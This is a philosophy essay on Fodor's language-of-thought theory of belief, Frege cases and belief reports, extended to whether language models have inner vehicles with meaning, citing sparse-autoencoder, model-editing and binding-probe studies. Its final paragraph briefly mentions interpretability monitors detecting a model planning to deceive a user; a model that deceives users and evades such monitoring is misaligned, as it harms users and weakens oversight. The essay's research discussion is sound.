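Aydede's *Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives examples that support the first and fourth conditions. Suppose "believes that Brutus killed Caesar" were a single unstructured predicate, like "is bald". Then it would be an accident that "Brutus" also occurs in "believes that the Romans loved Brutus", just as it is an accident that "cat" occurs in "catalogue". In another example, John believes that all police officers are corrupt and then learns that Smith's brother is a police officer. We expect him to conclude that Smith's brother is corrupt, which reuses parts of the two earlier beliefs.

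Fodor considers a theory he takes from Carnap, on which a belief relates a person to a sentence of their own language that they are disposed to utter. Sentences seem to be good candidates for what people believe because they have parts and logical form, people say them, and a sentence about the evening star differs from one about the morning star. But Fodor finds seven problems with the theory. For instance, animals have beliefs but no language, and learning a first language seems to require beliefs that a child would need before knowing the language.

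Fodor's solution is to keep the sentences but put them inside the believer, in an internal code that nobody speaks. His theory, as Aydede states it, is roughly:

A person believes that P if and only if they have a mental representation that plays the role of a belief and means that P.

If m plays the role of a desire instead, the person wants P to be the case. The theory still relates people to propositions, but only through a physical item in the head. This removes the puzzle of how a proposition, an abstract object, could influence what a body does.

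Belief reports are in English, but the inner sentence isn't. Fodor suggested in 1978 that an inner sentence corresponds to an English one if it plays the right causal role when the believer says the English sentence in the normal way. So Lois believes that Superman can fly if she has the inner sentence that would normally lead her to say "Superman can fly". It is less clear how this applies to Galileo, who spoke no English, or to a dog.

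### The formality condition

The central principle of Fodor's "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, 1981) is the formality condition. According to this condition, mental processes respond only to the form of mental representations and have no access to semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. Fodor admits that he can't define "form" exactly. Roughly, a formal operation applies to a symbol because of its shape. For example, a program that sorts names alphabetically puts "Cicero" before "Tully" without any information about whom the names refer to.

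Fodor illustrates the condition with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It appeared to move blocks around on request, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something like English. There were no blocks, but Winograd had arranged the program's memory so that its data were what they would have been if there had been. On Fodor's description, all the program's beliefs were false, and this made no difference to how it ran. He calls the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Similarly, a machine that answered a question about baseball by printing the name of the pitcher Robin Roberts would do the same calculation whether or not anyone took the name to stand for him.

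Fodor's reason for thinking that minds are similar begins with two rules:

- (a) If P is the case, do such and such.
- (b) If you believe that P is the case, do such and such.

If you believe P and P is false, (b) requires you to act and (a) requires you not to. Yet you can't try to follow (a) in a different way from (b), because once you have done everything you can to find out whether P, there is nothing more to do for either rule. Fodor illustrates this with a third rule, which tells you to do such and such if P is the case, whether or not you believe that it is. He compares it to the advice to "buy low, sell high", which is easy to understand but no help. He offers the argument only as a sketch, but it makes it plausible that no mental operation depends on whether one's belief is true, as distinct from whether one has it.

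Under this condition, only form affects what a representation does, so two representations that have different effects in the same mind must differ in form. In Frege cases, such as "the morning star" and "the evening star", two expressions refer to the same thing but differ in form. What a representation refers to therefore can't determine its effects in the mind.

### The argument from Oedipus

In the Greek story, Oedipus marries Jocasta, the queen of Thebes, without knowing that she is his mother. Fodor uses the story to ask how psychologists should classify desires. A transparent classification counts Oedipus's desire to marry Jocasta and a desire to marry his mother as the same desire, because they concern the same woman, while an opaque classification counts them as two.

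Fodor argues that explanations of behaviour normally need the opaque reading. In another of his examples, John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If this is true opaquely, we can predict that he will call on his neighbour and say he wants to meet her. If we know only that it is true transparently, we can't predict this, because John may believe that the girl he wants to meet lives in Latvia and so have no reason to knock next door.

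We can put the argument together like this:

1. We attribute beliefs and desires to people in order to explain what they do.
2. Oedipus courts Jocasta because he wants to marry Jocasta. A desire to marry his mother would not explain this, and he would be horrified by the idea.
3. So wanting to marry Jocasta and wanting to marry his mother are different states.
4. "Jocasta" and "Oedipus's mother" refer to the same woman.
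5. If states differed only when they referred to different things, these two desires would be one state.
6. So two states can refer to the same things and still be different states.
7. The content of a state depends only on what it refers to.
8. So two states can have the same content and still be different states.

Steps 1 to 6 closely follow "Methodological Solipsism". Step 7 is the view of content that Fodor defends in "Substitution Arguments", where he also draws the conclusion in step 8.

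By itself, the Oedipus example shows only that having the same extension isn't enough to make two of a thinker's states the same, because a theory on which contents have structure can already distinguish the name "Jocasta" from the description "Oedipus's mother". Together with the cases of Cicero and Kripke's Peter, it suggests that no shared semantic property is enough. Fodor didn't need this more general claim, because he thought content consists only of reference.

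He also saw that thoughts with the same form aren't always the same belief. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", Sam's belief may be true and Misha's false, so in one respect they believe different things. In another respect they believe the same thing, which explains why both go to bed. In his 1980 paper, Fodor recommends using both classifications, one partly semantic and one based on function, and choosing between them according to what we want to explain.

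### Different beliefs without different contents

Frege would accept steps 1 to 6 but reject step 7. He would say that because the desires differ, their contents differ too, so content must be finer-grained than reference. Jacob (1993), in *Fodor, la psychologie scientifique et les attributions de croyance*, sets out the version of Frege's argument that Fodor answers in "Substitution Arguments". Jacob's example is the novelist Romain Gary, who also published as Émile Ajar. François believes that Gary had a moustache but would deny that Ajar did.

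1. The content of a complex expression depends on the contents of its parts.
2. The content of an expression is what it refers to.
3. So expressions that refer to the same thing can replace each other in any sentence without changing its truth value.
4. But replacing "Gary" with "Ajar" can turn a true report about François into a false one.
5. So the content of an expression isn't just what it refers to.

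Fodor agrees that if François can believe that Gary had a moustache without believing that Ajar did, these must be two beliefs. But he argues that it doesn't follow that they have different contents, unless content is the only thing that can distinguish one belief from another. Similarly, someone can own the hardback of a novel but not the paperback, even though both contain the same story.

That leaves two ways to distinguish the beliefs. We can introduce finer-grained contents, as Frege did, or say that the beliefs differ in something besides their content. Fodor takes the second approach, and Jacob's account of his work suggests several reasons why.

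If mental processes respond only to form, the belief about Gary and the belief about Ajar can have different effects only if they have different forms. It is then unclear what a further difference in content would explain.

Fodor also wanted to explain content in terms of natural science, and causal connections seem better suited to explaining reference than Fregean senses. On his theory, a mental symbol refers to cows because of a lawful connection between cows and the symbol. A horse on a dark night may also trigger the symbol, but only because cows do, and cows would trigger it even if horses didn't. This asymmetry is why the symbol means *cow* and why using it for a horse is a mistake.

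A third reason is that finer contents might be too fine for people to share. Fodor uses "holism" for the view that the content of a belief depends on everything a person takes to be relevant to whether it is true. People differ about what is relevant, so if holism were true, no two people would ever share a belief, and psychology could have no laws about what people with a given belief tend to do. Fodor rejects holism for that reason.

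In 1980 Fodor still held that beliefs about the same thing could differ in content, and that a difference in content always comes with a difference in form. He also thought a science of reference was impossible in practice. A scientific account of how thoughts about salt connect with salt would have to describe salt as sodium chloride, so psychologists would have to wait for chemists, and eventually for every other science. By 1994 he wanted psychology to have laws about reference. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, identify the resulting problem of whether computation over forms could keep track of content if content is a relation between the brain and the world.

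### Believer, content, vehicle and role

If content isn't enough to distinguish beliefs, a theory has to say what else belongs to them. In "Substitution Arguments", Fodor treats believing as a relation with four terms:

B(believer, content, vehicle, functional role)

Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, quotes Fodor as saying that two vehicles, or inner symbols, are of different kinds if they differ in syntax or express different propositions. Vehicles of different kinds can express the same proposition, just as two English sentences can. François can therefore have two vehicles with the same content, one corresponding to "Gary had a moustache" and the other to "Ajar had a moustache".

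The functional role is the part the vehicle plays in a person's thinking, especially in inference. Fodor says a rough theory could manage without this fourth term, but including it gives a sharper picture. Jacob gives an example where it matters. Two people each believe that a 400-kilogram bull is charging at them. One of them also believes that the souls of people trampled by bulls go straight to paradise, and wants to go there. Their beliefs about the bull have the same content and may have vehicles of the same kind, but only the person who doesn't hold the belief about paradise runs away.

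Jacob shows how this gives belief reports two readings. Let P be the content that Gary had a moustache, which on Fodor's view is also the content that Ajar had one. The less specific reading leaves the vehicle open:

There are a vehicle v and a role r such that B(François, P, v, r).

On this reading we can swap the names freely, because they contribute the same thing to P. The more specific reading identifies the vehicle as well:

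There is a role r such that B(François, P, g, r), where g is the vehicle in François's head that corresponds to "Romain Gary had a moustache".

Replacing g with the vehicle that corresponds to "Ajar had a moustache" makes the report false. The less specific reading is close to the transparent reading, and the more specific one is close to the opaque reading.

Fodor thinks that how closely a belief's vehicle must correspond to the reporter's sentence depends on the purpose of the report. If we want to predict how François will reply in a quiz about French novelists, the name used in the report matters a great deal. If we want to know what Galileo believed about the earth, an English sentence will do, although his vehicle was presumably more closely linked to Italian words.

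Jacob thinks this improves on Salmon's theory, which implies that François believes that Ajar had a moustache even if he firmly denies it. But Jacob also notes that Fodor has to give up a strict version of the first premise in the list about Gary and Ajar, because on the more specific reading, the truth of a report depends on something other than the contents of its parts.

Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, interprets Fodor as closer to Salmon. In Rupert's example, Mary believes that Mark Twain wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* but doesn't know that Twain's given name is Samuel Clemens. On this reading, Mary can't believe that Twain wrote the book without believing that Clemens did, because these are the same content. She can, however, be in the belief state that involves her "Twain" vehicle without being in one that involves a "Clemens" vehicle. We use the name "Twain"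 when we report her belief because it helps us predict that she will agree with "Mark Twain wrote it" and look puzzled at "Samuel Clemens wrote it". Jacob and Rupert agree about what is in the believer's head, but they disagree about whether the report that uses "Clemens" is false or merely unhelpful.

### Frege cases as exceptions

Fodor's view of content created a difficulty for his view of psychological laws. Aydede gives examples of the generalizations people use to explain each other's behaviour. One is that people who want something, and believe they can bring it about, will try to do so. Another is that sons avoid marrying their mothers. If we read these transparently, Oedipus violates both. He wanted not to marry the woman who was in fact his mother and believed he could avoid it, but he went out of his way to marry her.

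In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor replies that such laws hold only when other things are equal and that Oedipus is an exception. He argues that people usually succeed in what they set out to do, and that they could hardly do so if they were usually ignorant of the facts their success depended on, including facts about who is who. Frege cases must therefore be unusual, and the laws can hold despite unusual exceptions.

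Aydede finds this argument unsound and says that even a sound version would leave the exceptions unexplained. Oedipus's courtship had causes, and an ordinary description of what he wanted explains it very well. Some generalizations also work only if we read them opaquely. For example, people tend to feel safer when they believe that Superman is nearby, but mostly not when they believe that Clark Kent is nearby. It would be strange to treat the second case as an exception to a law about one man.

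Fodor can say that the vehicles explain these cases. But if they do, perhaps they explain everything, leaving content with no explanatory role. In a 1994 passage that Aydede quotes, Fodor himself worries that if the syntax of mental symbols determines behaviour, psychologists who still mention content may do so for merely sentimental reasons. The best answer comes from a comparison he had made earlier, which Jacob reports. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and this regularity is real even though the parents' genes cause it and their height does not. Similarly, a law about content could hold because of processes that respond only to the symbols' form.

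Height is a useful guide to genes because the two usually go together, and the comparison works only if content and form do too. In Frege cases, two vehicles have the same content, so content is a poor guide to form and laws about content can be expected to fail. How serious this is depends on how common such cases are. They may be rare when people deal with family and friends, but they are probably more common when we read about strangers, companies or chemicals that have several names.

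According to the review *Lot 2* (2009), Fodor's book *LOT 2* keeps his central thesis that mental states are relations to inner representations with syntactic structure. In the book, Fodor applies the theory to Kripke's puzzle about Paderewski. If content is reference, a man who believes that Paderewski was a pianist and that Paderewski was a politician ought to conclude that one person was both. Fodor argues that the man refuses to conclude this because he has two mental names for Paderewski. The names are spelled the same in English but differ in form in the inner language, and an inference that combines the two beliefs requires a name with the same form in both. *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) argues that most of what the book says about Frege's problem is mistaken.

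The explanation requires a way to count mental names that doesn't rely on the person's refusal to draw the conclusion. Otherwise, the refusal would be our only evidence for the two names that are supposed to explain it. For humans, we might look at how they learned the name, how quickly they recall facts, or perhaps their brain activity.

### Is the functional role part of the content?

Jacob presents Fodor with a dilemma about the fourth term of the belief relation. The functional role belongs either to what the vehicle causes or to the belief's content.

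If the role belongs to what the vehicle causes, then the two people in front of the bull have vehicles of the same kind with different effects. A vehicle's syntax then doesn't fully determine what it does, although the formality condition seemed to imply that it would. If the role belongs to the content, then content is no longer just reference, and Fodor's objection to holism applies to his own theory, because the role depends on everything else the person believes.

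Fodor can probably accept the first option without much loss. In a passage Aydede quotes, he says that a thing's causal role depends on what it is, on the laws, and on what else is around. The person who stands still has another belief, about paradise, which has its own vehicle. Each step in that person's reasoning can still respond to form alone, even though the whole chain depends on many vehicles. The formality condition rules out processes that respond to truth or reference, and the bull example doesn't require one. Jacob himself makes a similar suggestion, to distinguish a narrow causal role that depends only on the symbol's syntax from a wider one that depends on its surroundings.

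This reply makes it harder to say when two people share a belief. If a belief's functional role partly determines which belief it is, and everyone's other beliefs differ, then no two people are ever in exactly the same belief state. Jacob thinks Fodor has to accept this and say that their different states share a content. That is enough for the less specific kind of report, but the more specific kind also mentions a vehicle, so it requires a way to identify the same vehicle in different people.

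### Can two people have the same vehicle?

Aydede argues that Fodor has no way to say when vehicles in different people are the same. Fodor can't say that vehicles are the same if they have the same content, since he introduced them to distinguish beliefs with the same content. He can't rely on physical similarity either, because it is very unlikely that everyone who believes that snow is white has physically similar symbols in their brain. Rupert adds that the number of neurons and how they connect vary greatly from person to person.

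The remaining option is to compare the symbols' roles in our thinking. Suppose you and I both tend to conclude that someone is unmarried when we learn that he is a bachelor. You also tend to conclude that he is neurotic, and I don't. If every such tendency counts, our symbols for bachelors differ. If only some count, we need a principled way to choose them. Fodor follows Quine in denying that anyone can separate out the inferences that are correct simply because of what "bachelor" means, which would be the obvious ones to choose. There may also be too few such inferences to give every symbol a role of its own.

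Fodor uses this argument against people who identify content with functional role. Aydede argues that it works equally well against identifying *vehicles* by their functional role. If people can't share finely divided contents, they can't share finely divided vehicles either, and calling the difference syntactic doesn't change this.

An appendix to *The Elm and the Expert* gives a test for whether two symbols are of the same kind. Two symbols that can appear on a machine's tape are of the same kind if every process in the machine that produces a certain output state from one would have produced the very same output state from the other. A second clause extends the test backwards, from the symbols a process produces to the symbols it started with. The test doesn't mention meaning or any particular inference, and it seems reasonable within one machine. It is hard to apply across two machines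 because they can't literally share an output state. We would have to ask whether their outputs were of the same kind, which is what the test was supposed to determine. Aydede considers extending the test to two thinkers and concludes that this begs the question.

Rupert illustrates the problem with a crowd. A villain approaches while Clark Kent is standing in front of some television cameras. Some people run away, while others gather round Kent and beg him to fight. Apparently, those who stay think of him as Superman and those who run think of him only as Kent. Explaining each group's behaviour in Fodor's way seems to require that the group's members share a vehicle.

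A defender of Fodor could reply that the people in the crowd don't need exactly the same inner symbol. They all learned the word "Superman", and each has some symbol that the word normally activates. We can group these symbols by their connection to the word, even if they differ in other ways. This fits Fodor's remark that the purpose of a report determines how closely a vehicle has to correspond to a sentence. But it makes the sameness of vehicles depend on public language, which is awkward for a theory that posited inner sentences partly to allow for believers without language. It also can't distinguish Peter's two symbols for Paderewski, since the same word activates both.

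### Is reference enough for content?

Even if Fodor can identify vehicles, reference alone might not be enough for content. In *Reference and Naturalism*, Akeel Bilgrami asks whether a purely referential account can survive Frege's and Kripke's puzzles. One reason for doubt is that such an account can make a rational person seem irrational. Oedipus believes that he is marrying Jocasta and that he is not marrying his mother. If only reference matters, these beliefs contradict each other, because Jocasta is his mother. But Oedipus does not know this, and he has reasoned well from what he does know.

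Fodor can answer that being rational means avoiding the contradictions one can detect, and that one detects them by their form, just as logicians check whether an argument is valid by its form. This seems a good answer, but it means that on Fodor's theory we can't use content to judge whether a person is thinking sensibly. Many philosophers wanted a notion of content partly for that purpose.

Bilgrami also challenges part of the case against finer contents. Fodor is an atomist, who thinks a creature could have a single belief content and no others. He even suggests that a creature's entire mental life might be the thought that three is a prime number. Anatomists deny that one content can exist alone, and holists go further, claiming that each content depends on most or all of the others. Bilgrami argues that Fodor and his co-author Ernest Lepore rely on atomism at a crucial point in their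 criticism of holists. If so, someone who rejects atomism has less reason to fear that finer contents will lead to holism, and Frege's solution becomes more attractive again.

Rupert defends the referential view by explaining why it seems wrong. To learn a word, people usually have to master reliable inferences that involve it. For example, a child learning "dog" also learns that dogs are animals. Rupert thinks these inferences help set up the causal connection between the child's symbol and dogs, and that connection gives the symbol its content. Because we depend so heavily on these inferences, we mistake them for part of the content. So when two of someone's symbols figure in different inferences, we conclude that they differ in content, when they differ only as vehicles.

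Rupert calls this solution "quasi-syntactic" because the symbols differ in something other than their meaning. It explains why people would have Frege's intuitions even if Frege were wrong. But a Fregean can accept everything Rupert says about how children learn and still hold that some of the inferences are part of the content. Rupert's explanation is therefore most persuasive to someone who has another reason to identify content with reference, such as a successful causal theory of what mental symbols stand for.

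### Applying the argument to a language model

Suppose a language model works as an office assistant. A manager tells it to send a draft report to Okafor and to make sure the new auditor doesn't get it. Okafor is the new auditor, but nothing the model has received indicates this. The model sends the draft to Okafor.

It seems right to say that the model believed Okafor would receive the draft. "Okafor" and "the new auditor" refer to the same person, so the extension-matching rule, even when applied to each part of a sentence, implies that the model also believed the new auditor would receive it. But if the model had held that belief in the sense that helps explain behaviour, we would have expected it to stop or ask the manager what to do, and it did neither. The rule therefore attributes a belief that leads to a wrong prediction. The rule that uses intensions has the same problem if we replace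 "the new auditor" with a second name for Okafor.

This part of the argument assumes only that we attribute beliefs to models to explain what they do, and that a model can act differently depending on which of two expressions for the same thing is used. An interpretationist can accept both premises, because neither depends on what is inside the model. Experimenters can test the second by observing the model's behaviour. If a model always treated two expressions alike, the argument would give us no reason to distinguish its beliefs about what they refer to.

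Matching by reference still has a use on Fodor's view. On the less specific reading, it is true that the model believed the new auditor would receive the draft, because the new auditor is Okafor and the model believed Okafor would receive it. This reading requires only a match in content, which for Fodor means a match in what each part of the sentence refers to. He connects predicates with properties, which are finer than the sets that the extension-matching rule uses, so "has a heart" and "has kidneys" can have different contents even if they apply to exactly the same animals. The more specific reading also requires the model to have a vehicle that corresponds closely enough to the reporter's words.

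To apply this second reading to language models, we need a further premise about what is inside them. A language model satisfies the formality condition in the same way as Fodor's baseball machine, because it runs on a computer and its arithmetic operates on numbers regardless of what they stand for. But this doesn't show that the model has vehicles. It has them only if some pattern in its weights or activations carries a content and we can identify the same pattern on different occasions without relying on that content. A difference between two such patterns must also explain why the model treats "Okafor" and "the new auditor" differently.

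Aydede's problem is easier to solve for some models than for others. Two copies of one model have the same weights, so we can compare their activations number by number, which nobody can do with two human brains. Separately trained models don't share weights, so anyone who says, on the more specific reading, that two of them believe Okafor will receive the draft still has to explain what makes a pattern in one the same vehicle as a pattern in the other.

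## Does anything inside a language model have both a meaning and a form?

Fodor thought that every belief involves an inner symbol with both a form and a meaning, so he could hold that two beliefs with the same content are different beliefs. To say the same of a language model, we have to find something inside it that has both a form and a meaning. Some philosophers and linguists doubt that a model's words mean anything. If they don't, they would have no extension to share with our words. Others doubt that a network of vectors contains anything like a symbol.

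### Words that come with a history

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller concluded in 2020 that a model that learns from text alone can't learn what words mean, because it has no contact with the things people use words to talk about. The model seems to be in the same position as someone trying to learn Hungarian from a dictionary written entirely in Hungarian, who can only look up words and find more Hungarian words.

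Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied with an argument from externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head determine what the speaker's words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, retell one of their examples. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads, on an unreliable web page, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Her only belief about Peano is mistaken, so it can't be what makes her use of the name refer to him. It refers to him because of the people who passed the name down to her.

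Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model is in much the same position. It learns from words that people have long used for particular things, and this history of use is enough for its words to refer, provided that the model belongs to our linguistic community. If so, "Paris is in France" has the same extension when a model produces it as when we do.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a term's history doesn't generally ground what it refers to. This would mean that a model can't acquire reference just by picking up words that have the right history. Ostertag is objecting to Mandelkern and Linzen, who say that "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes the same, because H2O figures in the history of the word.

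Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, my word doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it. They know of no clear argument that models can or can't have it. Millière and Buckner describe two ways to do without it. Koch argues that a model's design can replace this intention, because engineers built the model to continue past patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement, pointing out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily.

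### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask how much we can explain without attributing mental states to a model. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the machine made it by accident, because its marks come from marks the biographer made. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning.

Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying can't be the whole explanation. If a program picks single words at random from a library and happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think that each word refers or means something but the string does not, because the words came together only by luck. A program that replaces the names in a human-written sentence with other names might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false,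 but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that modern models reliably preserve a similar property, which they call intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

On this account each word still gets its reference from earlier uses of the same word, so names that a model makes up are a problem. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person and state true facts about them under an invented name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though presumably nobody in the training data had used it for him. In a harder version of the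 task, the model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model made them. Lederman and Mahowald didn't measure how reliably models can do this, and they assume success to see what would follow.

Some person's intention might give a model's words their reference, but Lederman and Mahowald raise an objection to each candidate. They argue that the people who rate a model's answers during training can't be essential, because a model without that training could probably do the task as well. The makers' plans can't be essential either. If two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd for only the chatbot's words to mean something. The user who writes the prompt also seems unnecessary, since a random process might produce the same prompt. They think the reader is the most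 promising candidate, but a reader could just as easily understand a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand, which they hold means nothing.

They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, which an interpretationist can accept as literally true. Pepp proposes a weaker explanation based on a basic ability to have a thing in mind, which doesn't require full beliefs or intentions.

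The example also shows how easy it is to create a Frege case for a model. Suppose someone copies only the sentence "Marion Starlight wrote a pamphlet" into a new conversation. If the name still refers to Robespierre there, the model has two names for him and no information linking them.

### Do words need a speaker's intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think all of this gives models too much credit. In one example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see the cricket bat and naturally assumes she means that, yet most people would judge that what she said is false. So her intention helps to determine what her word means, even when her audience has a more natural interpretation available.

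They think the same goes for words that aren't ambiguous. Marks on paper could have meant anything and get their meanings from conventions, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English. The speaker's intention needn't be conscious. Sita only needs to have two separate concepts that she expresses with "bat", one of which explains why she spoke.

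Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a model can't have even this much. The program that splits text into tokens picks out frequent strings of letters, which needn't be units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same number, and so the same vector, whether the text is about animals or cricket. Nothing in the network marks its vectors as standing for language, since the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans. And because the network is trained to predict tokens, any intentions that resulted would be about tokens. When a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, and we often learn something true that way. They call this "ersatz" meaning.

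The claim about the vector for "bat" is true only of the word's initial vector. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that older systems such as Word2vec had one fixed vector for "bank", whether it concerned rivers or money, and that transformers, the networks behind current models, improved on them by replacing the fixed vector with one that depends on the surrounding words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which gets different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical play". So a model can have different internal states for the two senses of "bat", and one of them can help to cause its answer, which looks rather like what Sita has.

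Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that we can still interpret any set of vectors in endless ways. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that models respond to the statistics of text and not to whether it is intelligible. But an externalist would expect this result. The two models are the same inside, but their words mean different things because the models learned them from different communities, a point Stalnaker made with his example of Berdichev. The thought experiment is therefore a problem only for people who already think that meaning has to be in the head.

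Grindrod suggests that we have been using the wrong standard. Philosophers have separate theories of how mental states get their content and how words get their meaning, and a model might meet the conditions for using words meaningfully without meeting those for having mental content. On Gareth Evans's account of naming practices, for example, a model could use an existing name meaningfully even though it couldn't be a "producer", one of the people whose dealings with the thing named sustain the practice. This is a reason to think the model's outputs are meaningful, but a matching rule for belief also requires an inner state with an extension.

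### From words to inner states

According to Millière and Buckner, theories of what an inner state represents have converged on two conditions. The state must carry information about something, which roughly means that the thing reliably causes the state. The system must also use that information, so that changing the state would change its behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is about.

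The state must also be capable of being wrong, as Fodor's symbol for cows is when a horse triggers it. Philosophers usually allow for this by asking what the state's history gave it the function of detecting. Evolution gives states in animals such functions, and training might do the same for states in language models.

Learning to predict text might only produce states whose function concerns text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on human preferences can produce states whose function concerns the world, because it favours internal states that help the model give factually accurate answers. If they are right, a model's state can have the function of carrying information about Paris, and can misrepresent Paris, even though the model has never seen the city.

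Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill prefer to locate a word's meaning in its connections with other words. That doesn't help a rule that compares extensions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that connections by themselves don't determine the word's meaning. An electronic circuit can follow the pattern for "and" perfectly while its ones and zeros stand for high and low voltage.

A state whose function is to carry information about Cicero also carries information about Tully, since they are the same man. So if this way of giving models content works, it gives them the coarse kind of content that Fodor had in mind, and a model's separate beliefs about Cicero and Tully would have to differ in form.

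### When does the same vehicle occur twice?

On paper, two occurrences of "Cicero" have the same form because they have the same letters. In a language model, every occurrence of a token starts with the same vector, and the tokens for "Tully" start with different ones, so the names clearly differ in form at this stage. But these starting vectors come too early in the model's processing to be beliefs, and later vectors also reflect the preceding text. If two later vectors had the same form only when all their numbers matched, the same form would hardly ever occur twice.

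It makes more sense to look for a component that recurs in vectors that otherwise differ. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few units from a very large set. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in which the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only around 100 active at any moment. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, though Claude did much of the interpreting. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes to other bridges. When the researchers amplified this unit, Claude talked obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge.

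A unit like this is a good candidate for a vehicle, because it recurs and has effects. But Fodor needs two vehicles for one content, and this unit is a single vehicle for something that reaches the model in many forms. If a model had one unit for Cicero that responded equally to both of his names, and nothing else distinguished the names, it could hardly believe something of Cicero and not of Tully. If it had two units, researchers could alter the one for "Tully". If the model's answers about Tully then changed while its answers about Cicero stayed the same, that would be evidence that it had two vehicles for one content.

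Translations offer a similar test. Chalmers describes model-editing experiments in which researchers find the layer that matters most when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then retrain that layer until the answer is "Rome". The technique seems more sensitive to words than to concepts, since "Cheese" and "Fromage" are handled quite separately. This suggests that a model can have separate vehicles for the same content in English and French, although it could also be a limitation of the technique.

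Anders Søgaard uses a different kind of evidence to argue that models represent meanings. The vectors for words have nearly the same arrangement across languages, so the English word for cheese is positioned relative to its neighbours much as the French word is. But the two words could still have separate vehicles, just as two street maps of Paris share an arrangement even though you can tear up one and keep the other. A component active for both words would be better evidence of a shared vehicle, especially if altering it changed the model's answers in both languages.

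### Parts that can change places

So far we have looked for vehicles for single names, but a belief needs more than these. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised an objection to neural networks based on what philosophers call systematicity. Millière and Buckner explain systematicity with the example that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". We would expect this if thoughts, like sentences, consist of parts in a certain order. A neural network has no such parts built in, so it seems that it could learn one of the two thoughts without the other.

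Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network that isn't systematic is a poor model of thought, and that a network that is systematic merely implements a system of symbols. Someone who wants to apply Fodor's theory of belief to language models should hope that the models are systematic, because they would then contain the structured vehicles that the theory requires.

The evidence is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that, on artificial test languages, standard transformers put known words into familiar structures almost perfectly, but at first failed almost completely to build structures absent from their training, such as more deeply nested phrases. The models did much better after researchers removed some misleading patterns from the training data. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it matched human accuracy on new instructions.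 Critics replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as a larger number of repetitions.

### Who lives in Italy?

A list of active concepts doesn't tell us what a model believes. Suppose a model is given a text that says Greg lives in Italy and Carla lives in Peru. If probes find *Greg*, *Carla*, *Italy* and *Peru* in the activations, we still don't know which country the model links to which person. Researchers call this kind of link binding.

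Jiahai Feng and colleagues built a probe that tries to recover it, which Chalmers explains. It works in several steps:

1. A name probe finds the names in the text, such as "Greg".
2. A country probe finds the countries, such as "Italy".
3. A binding probe works out which name goes with which country.
4. The results go together to make a proposition, LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The third step relies on an earlier finding by Feng and Jacob Steinhardt. The vectors for a name and a country each contain a component that works like a tag, and the tags match when the name and country belong together. These components lie in a "binding subspace". If B(v) is the part of a vector v in that subspace, then B(Greg) ≈ B(Italy), whereas B(Greg) and B(Peru) differ.

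This is the best evidence so far that a model's states have the kind of structure Fodor wanted. The same tag can attach to different names, so Greg and Carla could be swapped. But the method shows only that the same parts can form different contents. To find the same content in two vehicles, an experimenter would have to give Greg a second name and test whether the model links Italy to one name but not the other.

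Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, asked whether binding survives in the "verbalizable workspace", a small portion of a model's activations that researchers can translate directly into words. The answer might matter for safety, because a monitor that found only the concepts of a model, a user and deception couldn't identify which of the two was planning to deceive the other. The experimenters wrote groups of sentences in which, for example, a doctor either treats someone or is treated, and comes either first or second in the sentence. They used several constructions, including active and passive ones, and tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters.

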